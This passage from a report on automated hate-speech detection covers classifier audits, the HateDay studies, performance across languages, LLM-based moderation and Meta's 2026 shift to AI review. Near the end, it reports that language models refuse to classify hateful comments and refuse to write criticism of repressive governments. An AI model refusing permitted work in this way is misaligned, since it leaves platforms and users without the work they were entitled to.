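Gaps in the training data may thus harm groups in opposite ways. If a group's name appears mostly in labelled abuse, the classifier flags harmless comments about the group. If the data contains little labelled abuse of a group, the classifier has few examples to learn from when recognising attacks on it. Even a dataset with many attacks may lack variety. Hartmann and colleagues mention a collection of tweets in which one author wrote 90% of the racist ones.

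Word swaps are more useful for studying false positives than misses. When the rest of a sentence is openly hateful, the score is already high, so the identity term can raise it only slightly. Raising the raw number *z* by 1 moves a score from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.95 only to 0.98. This is probably why Amazon's bias on words for Muslims and Jewish people disappeared on hateful sentences. The group's name would affect the score of an implicit attack much more if that score were near the threshold, but the templates were designed to avoid stereotypes. The templates also contain no sentences about disability, and HateXplain supplied only 31, too few to draw any conclusion.

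### The words behind the errors

Hartmann and colleagues also used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to a mistake. SHAP hides different combinations of words, gets a new score from the service each time, and calculates each word's average effect on the score. This took more than a million queries, even though the team analysed only the errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain.

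Identity terms often pushed scores up in the false positives, where they made up 26 of the 50 most influential words for Google's service. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" pushed scores down in the false negatives. A writer who phrases an attack as a compliment or as concern for someone's health is therefore more likely to get past the filter.

Two of the researchers then read a sample of the errors, 928 false positives and 1,086 misses, and sorted them by cause. The ranges are for the five services:

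| Cause of the miss | Share of misses |
|---|---|
| Implicit hate | 19–28% |
| Unfamiliar name or paraphrase for the target | 8–15% |
| Positive words | 4–9% |
| Researchers unsure | 12–18% |
| Researchers saw no hate | 7–12% |

Amazon had the most trouble with unfamiliar names and paraphrases, including a slur for Jewish people. The last two rows show that some of the misses in the audit may be labelling errors. The two readers agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of about 0.6.

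Neutral mentions of a group caused 27% of Microsoft's sampled false positives but only 6% of Perspective's. Perspective also missed more of ToxiGen's hateful sentences than any other service. Years of work on identity terms could have produced this pattern by reducing false positives and increasing misses, but so could a threshold too high for Perspective's scores or a lack of implicit hate in its training data. To separate these causes, Jigsaw would have to publish false positive and miss rates, for the same attacks on each group, before and after a fix for identity terms.

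### Audits of hate against particular groups

Studies of single groups also find both kinds of error. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Mihaljević and Steffen, in which Perspective recognised antisemitic content only at a very basic level. It performed poorly when the antisemitism was implicit and often flagged text arguing against antisemitism.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) tests Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose language models on a much larger set of 125 groups, using more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. The sentences combine the same parts in every possible way, so each group appears in the same statements. The systems often gave the same sentence very different scores, and they disagreed much more about some groups than about others. Lelkes, one of the researchers, says in an article from the Annenberg School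 for Communication that this leaves some communities "far more vulnerable to online hate than others".

The comparison can't show which system is right when two disagree, and artificial sentences may not resemble what people post. But it does show that a website's choice of supplier affects which groups its filter protects. Hartmann makes a related point in the Weizenbaum Institute interview *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025). Many sites rely on the same few services, so if one service often misses attacks on disabled people, those attacks can get through on every site that uses it.

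## How detection performs on ordinary posts and across languages

The 2025 audit of five commercial services used datasets in which about half the texts were hateful, whereas fewer than one in a hundred tweets are. A service can do well in such an audit and still send moderators mostly harmless tweets, while ranking many hateful ones too low for moderators to reach.

### What changes when hate is rare

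The invented classifier from the discussion of thresholds had an ROC AUC of 97%. On a test set that was half hateful, its average precision, which measures how well it ranks comments, would also be about 97%. On a site where 0.7% of comments are hateful, it would be about 46%, because there would be 142 harmless comments for each hateful one instead of one.

Test sets also differ from ordinary posts in content. To build them, researchers usually search for slurs or collect posts from people already known for abuse, as Jigsaw did with blocked Wikipedia users. Much of the hate they find this way is easy to recognise. Ordinary posts include many that only look hateful, such as friends swearing at each other.

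### A random day on Twitter

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured detection performance on ordinary posts, using 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022. The sample covers eight languages and four countries: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. Three annotators judged each tweet, and on average 0.7% were hateful.

The team then ran publicly available classifiers on the tweets, on existing academic datasets and on the test sentences written for HateCheck. The table shows average precision for all models and settings combined, and for Perspective's identity-attack score in English.

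| Test data | Overall average | Perspective, English |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 87.2% | 95.1% |
| Academic datasets | 40% | 58.9% |
| HateDay | 9.4% | 10.1% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 52.9% for Perspective on the academic data, which makes little difference to the comparison.)

Most of the fall in average precision, from 87.2% on HateCheck to 9.4% on HateDay, may be because hate is much rarer in HateDay. Random scores would get nearly 70% on HateCheck, where more than two-thirds of the sentences are hateful, but only about 0.7% on HateDay. If the scores follow bell curves, as in the invented example, 9.4% on HateDay corresponds to an ROC AUC of about 86%, and 87.2% on HateCheck to only about 77%. This conversion is rough because both figures are averages over very different languages. Still, it suggests that the models rank ordinary tweets no worse than they rank HateCheck's sentences,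 many of which are harmless but closely resemble hate.

A larger study of tweets from the same day supports this reading. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, found that about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. However, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. Moderators can use the scores to choose which tweets to review, but a site that used them to delete tweets automatically would either miss much of the hate or remove many harmless posts.

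In the 2026 study, Perspective scored low but still had the highest average precision of the public classifiers in every language and country except the United States. Hartmann and colleagues conclude in their review that the whole field has tuned its models to the wrong conditions.

### Which hateful tweets the models missed

In HateDay, attacks on people for their gender or politics made up a larger share of the hateful tweets that classifiers missed than of hateful tweets overall. Ambiguous tweets were also over-represented among the misses.

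Some of that ambiguity is in the labels. Annotators in the 2026 study agreed moderately on whether a tweet was hateful, offensive or neutral, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50. Of the 423 hateful tweets that the paper breaks down by annotator votes, 103 had been called hateful by all three annotators and 169 by only one. Those 169 counted as hateful because the lead researcher reread every tweet with at least one "hate" vote. Under a simple majority vote, they would not have counted as hateful, and neither would the coded remark about the "tribe" and the bank. The rereading probably caught some real hate, but it also made many of the labels depend on one person's judgement.

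Merely offensive tweets, which are insulting or profane but don't attack a protected group, cause misses indirectly. They aren't hate speech under Twitter's rules, but on average they made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, or about 57 of the top 150 in a sample of 30,000. If moderators have time to review only those 150, each offensive tweet among them can keep a hateful one from being reviewed. Tweets that quote hate to report or condemn it have the same effect.

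### Whether political hatred counts

HateDay treats political affiliation as a characteristic that hate speech can target, alongside race, religion and gender. Many definitions leave it out, including the Twitter policy that the 2026 study applied. Under that policy, an average of 0.29% of tweets across the eight languages were hateful. Both studies sampled the same day, so the narrower definition probably explains much of the difference from HateDay's 0.7%.

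People can change their party more easily than their ethnicity, and contempt for a party is an ordinary part of democratic argument. A filter that treated such contempt as hate would remove a lot of legitimate speech. But party and ethnicity are hard to separate in some countries. One tweet from Ghana, in a dataset of African languages, says that the Ewe people who belong to the NDC, a political party, are all animals. Annotators classified it under politics, but it also attacks an ethnic group.

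Whether a study includes political targets has a large effect on how much hate it finds but seems to matter less for how well classifiers detect it. Perspective's average precision in English was 10.1% with political targets included and 11% in the 2026 study without them.

### How much hate human reviewers can catch

If software can rank tweets but can't reliably decide which to remove, how much hate goes undetected depends on how far down the list moderators read. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that in most HateDay settings, checking the top 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hate, and checking the top 10% would catch 70% to 90%.

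The second step is much less efficient. Suppose a platform receives a million tweets a day, 7,000 of them hateful. At the midpoints of those ranges, the first 10,000 tweets that moderators read contain about 2,100 hateful ones, or one in five. The next 90,000 contain about 3,500, or one in 26. Around 1,400 hateful tweets remain among the 900,000 that nobody reads.

The 2026 study expressed this kind of trade-off as the number of moderators needed. It assumed that each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three moderators read each tweet, or about 267 finished tweets per moderator per day. On the platform with a million tweets, reading the top 1% would take 38 moderators and the top 10% would take 375.

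Twitter had too few moderators to read most hateful tweets. Using staffing numbers that the company reported in 2023, Tonneau and colleagues estimated the share of hateful tweets its moderators could have read in each language with reported staffing. The share ranged from about 1% in Spanish to 25% in German.

Reading 80% of the hateful tweets in all eight languages would take about 26,700 moderators and cost 16.6% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. If each tweet had one reader and moderators read 200 tweets an hour, it would take about 4,400 moderators and cost 2.8%. This is cheaper partly because each tweet gets only one hurried decision, which the simulation assumes is correct. Given how often the trained annotators disagreed, hurried moderators would probably miss some of the hate they read.

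A platform can save money by concentrating on the tweets most people see. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares ten minutes after posting, and the most popular 11% had 80% of all the engagement. The team therefore also ranked tweets by

priority = hate score × ln(1 + engagement)

With this ranking, preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets would cost 7.9% of revenue, about half as much as reading 80% of the hateful tweets.

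The formula suits hate that spreads widely, but it fails for abuse sent to one person. A threat that nobody has liked, shared or answered has an engagement of 0. Since ln(1) is 0, its priority is also 0, however high its hate score. Moderators would read it last, even though the person it threatens may already have seen it.

These estimates apply to public models. HateDay tested classifiers available in 2024. Platforms may have better ones, which could also use information such as the author's history or reports from other users. The 2026 study also tested GPT-5.1, a newer general-purpose language model, but it too reached high recall only with very low precision. Both studies cover text from one day on one platform, so they can't show how detection changes during an election or a war, or how well it works on images and video.

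Very severe hate is especially hard to study with random samples. The 2026 study's sample of 30,000 English tweets contained only one example of violent hate, such as a direct threat or a call for extermination, which is too few to estimate how often classifiers miss it in English. Across all eight languages, the sample contained 60 such tweets in 240,000, which implies that about 11,000 were posted in these languages that day.

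### Differences between languages and countries

Hate was five times as common in French tweets as in Portuguese ones. The table shows the 2026 study's counts for samples of 30,000 tweets per language, along with Perspective's average precision. The last column divides average precision by the share of hateful tweets, which is roughly the average precision random scores would achieve.

| Language | Hateful tweets | Average precision | Compared with random scores |
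|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 (0.60%) | 31% | 51 times |
| Spanish | 97 (0.32%) | 28% | 87 times |
| Portuguese | 32 (0.11%) | 21% | 197 times |
| German | 74 (0.25%) | 12% | 49 times |
| English | 58 (0.19%) | 11% | 57 times |
| Arabic | 76 (0.25%) | 8% | 32 times |
| Indonesian | 37 (0.12%) | 8% | 65 times |
| Turkish | 151 (0.50%) | 2% | 4 times |

Relative to random scores, Perspective did about equally well in English and French. Its average precision was much lower in English, but hate was also only a third as common there. Perspective clearly failed in Turkish, where it barely beat chance even though the second-highest share of hateful tweets should have made average precision higher. Someone who reads 200 Turkish tweets a day would see about one hateful tweet daily, compared with one every five days in Portuguese.

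In the simulation, about 1,000 moderators could prevent most of the engagement with hateful German tweets. Doing the same for Arabic would take at least ten times as many, because there are far more Arabic tweets and the classifier ranks them less accurately.

Results also vary among countries where English is the main language on Twitter. The best average precision was 28% for tweets from India, 10% for Kenya, 7% for the United States and 5% for Nigeria. India's figure is higher partly because more of its tweets are hateful, 0.56% compared with about 0.2% in the other three countries. The country samples are less representative than the language samples because researchers can identify the location of only about a quarter of users. They can also contain very few hateful tweets. HateDay's Kenyan sample had 31, so a recall of 50% measured on it would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage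 points.

In HateDay, performance across languages was more closely related to how well the groups attacked in the training data matched those attacked on Twitter than to the amount of labelled data. The correlation between this match and performance was 0.76. A large dataset made up mostly of racist posts gives a model little to learn from about attacks on women. For languages with little data, a small, well-chosen collection might therefore help more than a large one. But the comparison includes at most twelve languages and countries, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Languages with a good match may also have other advantages, such as more ordinary text for pretraining.

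### Languages with little labelled data

Benchmark scores can understate how much detection differs between languages. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports scores of 0.87 for English, 0.85 for Spanish and 0.81 for Urdu, using the best language model for each. On random tweets, average precision in French was about fifteen times as high as in Turkish. The benchmark gap for Urdu may be equally misleading, but researchers have not repeated the test on random Urdu posts.

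For many languages, even building a benchmark is difficult. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages, only two of which Twitter's search tools could identify. The team searched for hateful keywords, but most of the Hausa tweets they found in a pilot were harmless, partly because a word's meaning can depend on the region. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A filter that relies on the word alone will therefore either flag harmless posts from the north or miss some abuse from the south.

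For several languages, annotators picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive before the full labelling began. The share of hateful tweets still varies widely between the finished datasets, with 58% in Tigrinya and only 3% (147 tweets) in isiZulu. Models trained on these datasets reached a respectable average macro-F1 of 78%, but this score combines performance on hateful, abusive and neutral tweets, so it doesn't show how many hateful tweets the models missed. It is also a poor guide to how they would perform on a normal Tigrinya feed, where surely far fewer than 58% of tweets are hateful.

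Newer tools don't necessarily work equally well across languages. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small moderation model that applies whatever policy a site gives it, but its developers trained and tested it only in English. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), two systems built on language models had lower precision in Greek than in English and French because they flagged too many harmless Greek texts.

### Posts that mix languages

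Many people combine languages in one sentence or write one language in another's alphabet. Hinglish does both, mixing English with Hindi written in Roman letters. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) cites a 2024 test by Yadav and colleagues in which the best model, without training for the task, correctly classified only 54 of 100 Hinglish YouTube comments. It often misjudged statements containing words such as "rape" and "sex". These words can appear in a threat or in a victim's account of an assault, so classifying them correctly depends on the rest of the sentence.

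The 2026 paper tests this with pairs of sentences that contain the same slur and the same target, but only one sentence uses the slur as an attack. A classifier that relies on the slur would label both sentences the same way, so it would score 50% on individual sentences but never get both sentences in a pair right. The paper therefore measures how consistently a classifier gets both right.

Mixing languages doesn't always increase misses. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) rewrote each of 3,017 English posts as a mixture of Tamil and English. They trained a multilingual BERT model on English. Their system published posts the model scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to a moderator.

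| Result | English | Tamil-English mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts published | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| All posts sent to a moderator | 13.8% | 29.7% |

Mixing languages changed the system's decision on 26.5% of the posts, even though the posts were meant to keep the same meaning. The system published less hate because it sent many more posts to moderators. Posts entirely in Tamil caused more problems overall, which suggests that the model was weak in Tamil itself, not only in mixed text. Some interviewees in *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of moderation in languages with few resources, advised against multilingual models because these often misread the context.

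The low miss rate of 1.1% depends on having enough moderators. An automatic process produced the mixed-language posts, and the team discarded about a quarter of its output as inaccurate, so results on real mixed-language posts may differ. But if the pattern holds, a site with only as many Tamil-speaking moderators as the English workload requires would leave more than half of its mixed-language queue unread. If the site publishes posts before review, any hateful posts among those unread would stay up.

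## Whether large language models miss fewer hateful comments

A six-label classifier trained on the Wikipedia data learns identity hate from 1,405 examples. A large language model is trained on much of the public internet, including pages that explain old slanders and newer coded language, and it can follow written instructions. It should therefore catch more of the hate that contains no slurs. Tests on collections where half the examples are hateful partly support this. On ordinary tweets, however, even GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate only by flagging far more harmless posts than hateful ones.

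### How a language model reaches a decision

OpenAI's moderation service is the closest to an ordinary classifier. A site sends it text and gets back a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of several fixed categories. The current version also accepts images. One category covers hate and another covers hate that also threatens violence, so a site can review the most dangerous attacks first. However, the site can't change OpenAI's definition of hate.

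A guard model reads a written policy along with the comment. Meta's Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" and adds a code for the rule the text breaks, while Google's ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No". Both companies built these models mainly to check conversations with chatbots rather than public comments. The company Zentropi designed CoPE for platform rules. According to Karg's *Would it stay up?*, CoPE takes a policy in plain language and answers one yes-or-no question about a piece of content, with a level of confidence.

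The confidence comes from the probabilities a model gives to possible next words. Kumar converts them into a score like this:

*u* = ln *p*(yes) − ln *p*(no)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*/*T*))

*T* is a number that makes the scores more or less extreme. If *T* is 1 and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.60, the score is 0.33. A site that uses only the written answer publishes the comment because the answer is "no", but a site with a threshold of 0.3 flags it. What applies to thresholds for ordinary classifiers also applies here.

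The main advantage of a guard model is that a site can change its definition of hate by editing a sentence. HateDay counts attacks on people for their politics as hate, but Twitter's policy doesn't. The owner of a six-label classifier would have to relabel comments and retrain the model to switch between these definitions.

Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released one for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, and a site can prompt any general-purpose model to do the same. For example, the reworded comment about the church reads, "People from that church should leave the editing to those who can think." Twitch's rules forbid comments that express inferiority based on religion, including claims of mental deficiency. A model can identify the target as a religious group, state the implied claim that its members can't think, and match that claim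 to the rule. A classifier that has learned mostly from insults would find few of the cues it learned in this comment. A moderator can also check the written reasoning, although it may not reflect what led the model to its answer.

### Prompted models against AutoMod

Shukla and colleagues compared Twitch's AutoMod with seven language models that had 2 billion to 70 billion weights. They took 10,000 messages from their audit, half of them hateful, and gave each model a prompt of about 500 words containing Twitch's rules on hateful conduct. They provided no labelled examples and required each model to answer "hate" or "nothate".

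The language models had higher recall and F1 than AutoMod, but this is better evidence that AutoMod is weak than that the language models are good. AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages in the main audit, with an F1 of 32%. On a test set that is half hateful, a program that flagged every message would have a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%.

The language models also had advantages over AutoMod. All four datasets had been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the messages and their labels during training. AutoMod has to decide before a message appears in a live chat, while the researchers could wait for the language models to answer.

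Language models differ greatly in how many toxic comments they miss. When Yue showed them the comment being replied to, Claude Haiku missed 31% of toxic replies to toxic comments and Qwen missed 83%, but Haiku also flagged many harmless comments. These rates are for toxicity in general, so they don't show how well either model detects attacks on particular groups.

### Prompted and trained models on the Wikipedia labels

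Kumar compared language models that had no training on the task with versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5 that did. On the Wikipedia labels, the best model without task training was LLaDA-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights and fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. For each label, it gets a separate question asking whether the text expresses that label.

LLaDA-Instruct got its best micro-F1 on these labels with one wording of the question and its best macro-F1 with another. Micro-F1 mostly reflects the common labels, so a developer who picks the wording with the best micro-F1 may miss more of the rare, severe comments.

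Choosing the wording and the thresholds also required 200 labelled comments. At the rates in the Wikipedia training data, 200 random comments would contain about two examples of identity hate and probably no threats. Skipping training therefore reduces the need for labelled examples less than it seems to.

It is hard to tell from this test whether prompted or trained models miss fewer threats. The trained BERT did badly on the rare labels, and the test set probably contained only a handful of threats. On Reuters news stories labelled by topic, a trained RoBERTa still beat the best combination of models by almost 7 points. The combination reached a micro-F1 of 82.4%, even though one of its components had learned from a few labelled examples.

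Asking a separate question for each label multiplies the work, but combining the questions can make the results much worse. When Kumar put all the labels into one prompt with a blank for each answer, the model assigned the alphabetically first label to 99.4% of the texts in one dataset and all of them in another. Separate questions raised macro-F1 on Reuters from 10.9% to 38.2%. "Identity hate" is alphabetically first among the six Wikipedia labels, so the same fault would make a model apply it to almost every comment. The problem may be specific to models that fill in blanks, although Karg also found that asking CoPE two questions at once changed its answers.

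### Ordinary tweets

In HateDay, the small language models from 2024 did worse than classifiers trained on labelled posts. One likely reason is that the classifiers were trained on thousands of examples of where annotators draw the line between hate and mere offensiveness, while a small model has to infer that line from a short instruction. Offensive tweets are common enough on Twitter for those mislabelled as hateful to far outnumber the hateful ones.

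A bare yes or no is also a poor way to rank comments. On the invented site with 700 hateful comments among 100,000, a model that catches 90% of the hateful comments and flags 5% of the harmless ones would flag 630 hateful comments and 4,965 harmless ones. All 5,595 would have the same answer, so a moderator couldn't tell which to read first. Ranking them by the probability of "yes" helps only if the model assigns higher probabilities to real hate than to ordinary swearing.

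GPT-5.1's results in Tonneau and colleagues' 2026 study show that newer models still have this problem. However, only 0.29% of tweets in that study were hateful, so a model that caught 90% of the hateful tweets, with half of its flags correct, could wrongly flag only about one in 380 harmless tweets. Few human annotators are that consistent, so some of the apparent false positives would be arguable. Models released since then may do better, but a good result on ToxiGen or HateCheck wouldn't show that they do.

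### Wording, refusals and codes

Karg's project shows how much a policy's wording can affect CoPE's decisions. It uses CoPE to judge the same test statements under 29 versions of nine platforms' hate speech rules, dating from 2022 to 2026. CoPE made mistakes on short, broad rules. For example, Snapchat bans content that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination" on grounds such as religion or immigration status. CoPE flagged criticism of immigration policy under some versions of this rule, with a confidence of up to 79%.

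These errors are false positives, but a policy can cause misses in the same way. If a rule covers only slurs, threats and calls for violence, a model that applies it correctly will allow a politely worded stereotype. Twitch's rules explicitly cover negative stereotypes. They also list caste and immigration status among the protected characteristics, which gives a model a basis for flagging an attack on Dalits that a shorter list might not provide.

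CoPE's confidence in its answers can help catch some of these mistakes. Karg treats any answer with confidence below 65% as borderline, and most of CoPE's mistakes on statements with a known answer were in that range, apart from its errors on Snapchat's and TikTok's rules. A site could send comments with borderline answers to a moderator.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* found that systems disagree more about some groups than about others. A platform that replaces one model with another may therefore change which groups it protects, even if its rules stay the same.

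A general-purpose model may also refuse to classify a comment because its developers trained it to avoid hateful material, which leaves the software without a label. If the software treats a refusal as "not hateful", the most shocking comments are the most likely to get through. If it sends every refusal to a moderator, moderators have more comments to review. Guard models mostly avoid this problem because they are trained to classify such material.

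The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has studied refusals outside comment moderation. According to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026), models refused to write criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic ones. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that applications built on such models could unintentionally spread these restrictions. Writing criticism is a different task from classifying comments, so the finding doesn't give a refusal rate for moderation, but it is a reason to test for refusals separately in each country where a platform operates.

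Coded hate also remains difficult to detect. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video in which Hitler dances in front of Auschwitz. The text reads "- 6 million", followed by a juice-box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. A model that processes only the text has to recognize both the number and the pun. The meaning is much easier to recover if the model also processes the video. Language models can learn a code like this from people discussing it online, which gives them an advantage over a classifier trained in 2018, but they will always learn a new code some time after people start using it.

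### Cost and delay

The computation a model needs is roughly proportional to its number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens it processes. For a 50-token comment, a model with 8 billion weights that also reads a 700-token policy needs about 1,100 times as much computation as a standard BERT, which has about 110 million weights. Processing the policy once and storing the result reduces this to about 70 times, but if the model then writes 300 tokens of reasoning, it rises to about 500 times.

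A factor of 500 matters to a large platform, which has to make such decisions about hundreds of millions of posts a day, even though these figures are rough and computing gets cheaper every year. At 100 tokens a second, 300 tokens of reasoning also delay a comment by three seconds, which is awkward in a live chat, though harmless under a news article.

### Cascades and the limit on recall

A cascade saves most of this cost. A cheap classifier scores every comment, and the language model reads only those that score above a low threshold. The table shows how this would work on the invented site, assuming the classifier from the discussion of thresholds and a language model that catches 90% of the hateful comments it reads and flags 5% of the harmless ones.

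| Set-up | Comments the language model reads | Hateful, caught | Hateful, missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 100,000 | 630 | 70 | 4,965 |
| Classifier first, threshold 0.02 | 4,975 | 510 | 190 | 220 |
| Classifier first, threshold 0.50 | 251 | 167 | 533 | 3 |

With a threshold of 0.02, the cascade cuts the language model's work by 95% and removes nearly all the false positives. In practice, precision would improve less, because the harmless comments that the classifier passes on tend to look like hate, and the language model would wrongly flag more than 5% of them.

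The price is 120 more misses. The language model never sees the 133 hateful comments that score below 0.02, so the whole system can't catch more than 567 of the 700, or 81%, even if the language model is perfect. In general,

recall of the cascade = recall of the classifier × share of those comments that the language model catches

Since the second factor can't exceed 1, the product can't exceed the classifier's recall. Kumar proves a matching limit for F1, which can't exceed 2ρ / (1 + ρ) if a first step keeps a share ρ of the correct answers. In one of his datasets, of European legal texts, a quick search first picked 32 likely labels for each document and kept only 31.2% of the correct ones. No model choosing from those labels could have had an F1 above about 47%.

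The share of hate that a cascade can catch is lowest for the kind where a language model would help most. Perspective missed 75.4% of ToxiGen's hateful sentences, so a cascade that used Perspective at the same threshold could catch at most 24.6% of them, however well the second model understood stereotypes. Altered spelling causes a similar problem. Shukla and colleagues found that AutoMod blocked every test sentence containing a normally spelled offensive phrase, but only 4% when asterisks replaced some of the letters. Most language models would easily recognize such words if AutoMod passed them on.

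A site can send more of the hateful comments to the language model by lowering the first threshold, though the model would then have to process more comments overall. It can also give the language model a random sample of low-scoring comments. On the invented site, 5,000 comments from below 0.02 would contain about seven hateful ones. The language model would flag six of these along with about 250 harmless comments, and a moderator could check them all in a little over two hours. The six would be valuable for retraining the classifier, and after several weeks of sampling, the site could estimate how much hate the first stage was missing.

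Some platforms use the language model later in the process, just before human moderators review posts. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta has used language models to remove posts from the review queue when it is sure they break no rules. This frees moderators to read more suspicious posts. But if the model wrongly clears a coded attack, no moderator will see the post and catch the mistake.

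### Meta's move to AI moderation in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce "more advanced AI systems" for moderation over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that these systems are built on large language models. Meta said its earlier systems covered about 80 languages, while the new ones work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and can adapt to slang, emoji and regional code words.

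In the announcement's early results, one system found twice as much sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. None of the results covers hate speech. The scam results may also not carry over to it, because a fake shop can have obvious signs, such as a suspicious web address, that a sarcastic remark about a minority lacks.

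Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June that AI did half of Meta's content review. That headline refers to 90% of staff, whereas The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a *Financial Times* article, reports that Meta wants language models to handle more than 90% of review requests for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder also reports that Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark.

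#### What the 13% and 10% mean

Meta says that its latest tests show the systems making 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules and finding 10% more actual violations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes the full statement. Both figures are relative, and what the second says about misses depends on how many violations human reviewers find:

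| Violations found by people | Found by AI | Miss rate, people | Miss rate, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in 100 | 66 in 100 | 40% | 34% |
| 80 in 100 | 88 in 100 | 20% | 12% |

AI reduces misses by 15% in the first case and 40% in the second. Meta's statement gives neither starting point. The figures are also averages, so the systems could find many more scams than people do but miss more hate speech.

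According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and introduces the system only if it consistently does better than the current method. This procedure is sensible for obvious violations but works less well for coded hate, because the system gets no credit for catching an attack that the reviewers don't recognise. The Decoder adds that the models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so hate that reviewers overlooked would be labelled harmless in the training data.

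Meta's measurements may not reveal the problem. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company will also use AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If that AI misses the same codes as the AI that removes posts, the reported amount of hate will fall as more of it gets through. Regular checks by people from the targeted groups would guard against this.

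#### The criticism from employees

On 25 November 2026, *The Guardian* published criticism from several unnamed Meta employees. In passages quoted by Heer (2026) in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, one said that layoffs had left moderation with "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The employees also said that the AI systems handle nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts that break no rules. Meta rejected accusations of political bias and pointed to its test results and appeals process.

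Most of these complaints are about false positives, but they are also relevant to misses, because a platform that loses the people who read a language loses its best way to notice what the software lets through. Software can also perform poorly in a language it supports. Perspective's scores for Turkish tweets, for example, were near random.

The evidence on both sides is thin. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) points out that the account of team sizes comes from unnamed staff, and that Meta's figures come from its own tests, without published data to support them. The Guardian also cites 657 account takedowns that a monitoring group recorded in the first half of 2026, up from 210 in all of 2025, but doesn't say how many involved AI. Meta's systems combine language models with older algorithms, which makes it even harder for an outsider to tell which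 part made a mistake.

#### The Oversight Board's response

The Board's co-chairs welcomed Meta's plan in March with reservations. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues expect the plan to improve moderation in languages with few resources and reduce human reviewers' exposure to disturbing material. They also warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they urge Meta to publish its test results across cultures and conflict zones.

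In October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a study that will draw on confidential access to Meta's new system. The Board asked the public how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, how platforms should choose which posts to send to those reviewers, and how outsiders could audit the results. It has not yet published its report.

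## What platforms do about comments their filters miss

If Facebook's filters miss the remark about the "tribe" that "always walks away richer", its removal now depends mostly on whether a reader recognises the slander and reports it, and whether a moderator agrees.

### What happens to a reported comment

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU in the first half of that year, describes software that ranks reports for moderators by how severe the content seems, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A comment that the filter missed because its wording gave little evidence of hate may rank low for the same reason.

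Moderators may have a tool that highlights slurs, but it doesn't help when a hateful comment uses a word like "tribe" instead. If a moderator removes the comment, matching software can then find identical or nearly identical copies. Someone would have to report a reworded version separately.

If the moderator leaves the comment up, the person who reported it can ask for another review. Facebook received 1.94 million such requests about ordinary posts and comments in those six months, and it removed 190,252 items afterwards, or about one for every ten requests. These figures cover all of Facebook's rules, not just the one on hate.

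Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must first handle notices from "trusted flaggers", which are expert bodies appointed by national authorities. They sent Facebook only 83 notices about hate in the six months, and 64 of these led to a removal. Facebook removed 923,388 items for hateful conduct in the same period, so trusted flaggers were often right but found very little of the total. The count of 83 leaves out 339 notices that Meta could not assign to either Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to a removal.

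Users can also protect themselves by blocking accounts or listing words they don't want to see. A word list can hide slurs before a moderator acts. But to hide the remark about the bank, a user would have to block "tribe", which would also hide many harmless comments. Everyone else would still see the remark.

### How often platforms remove reported hate

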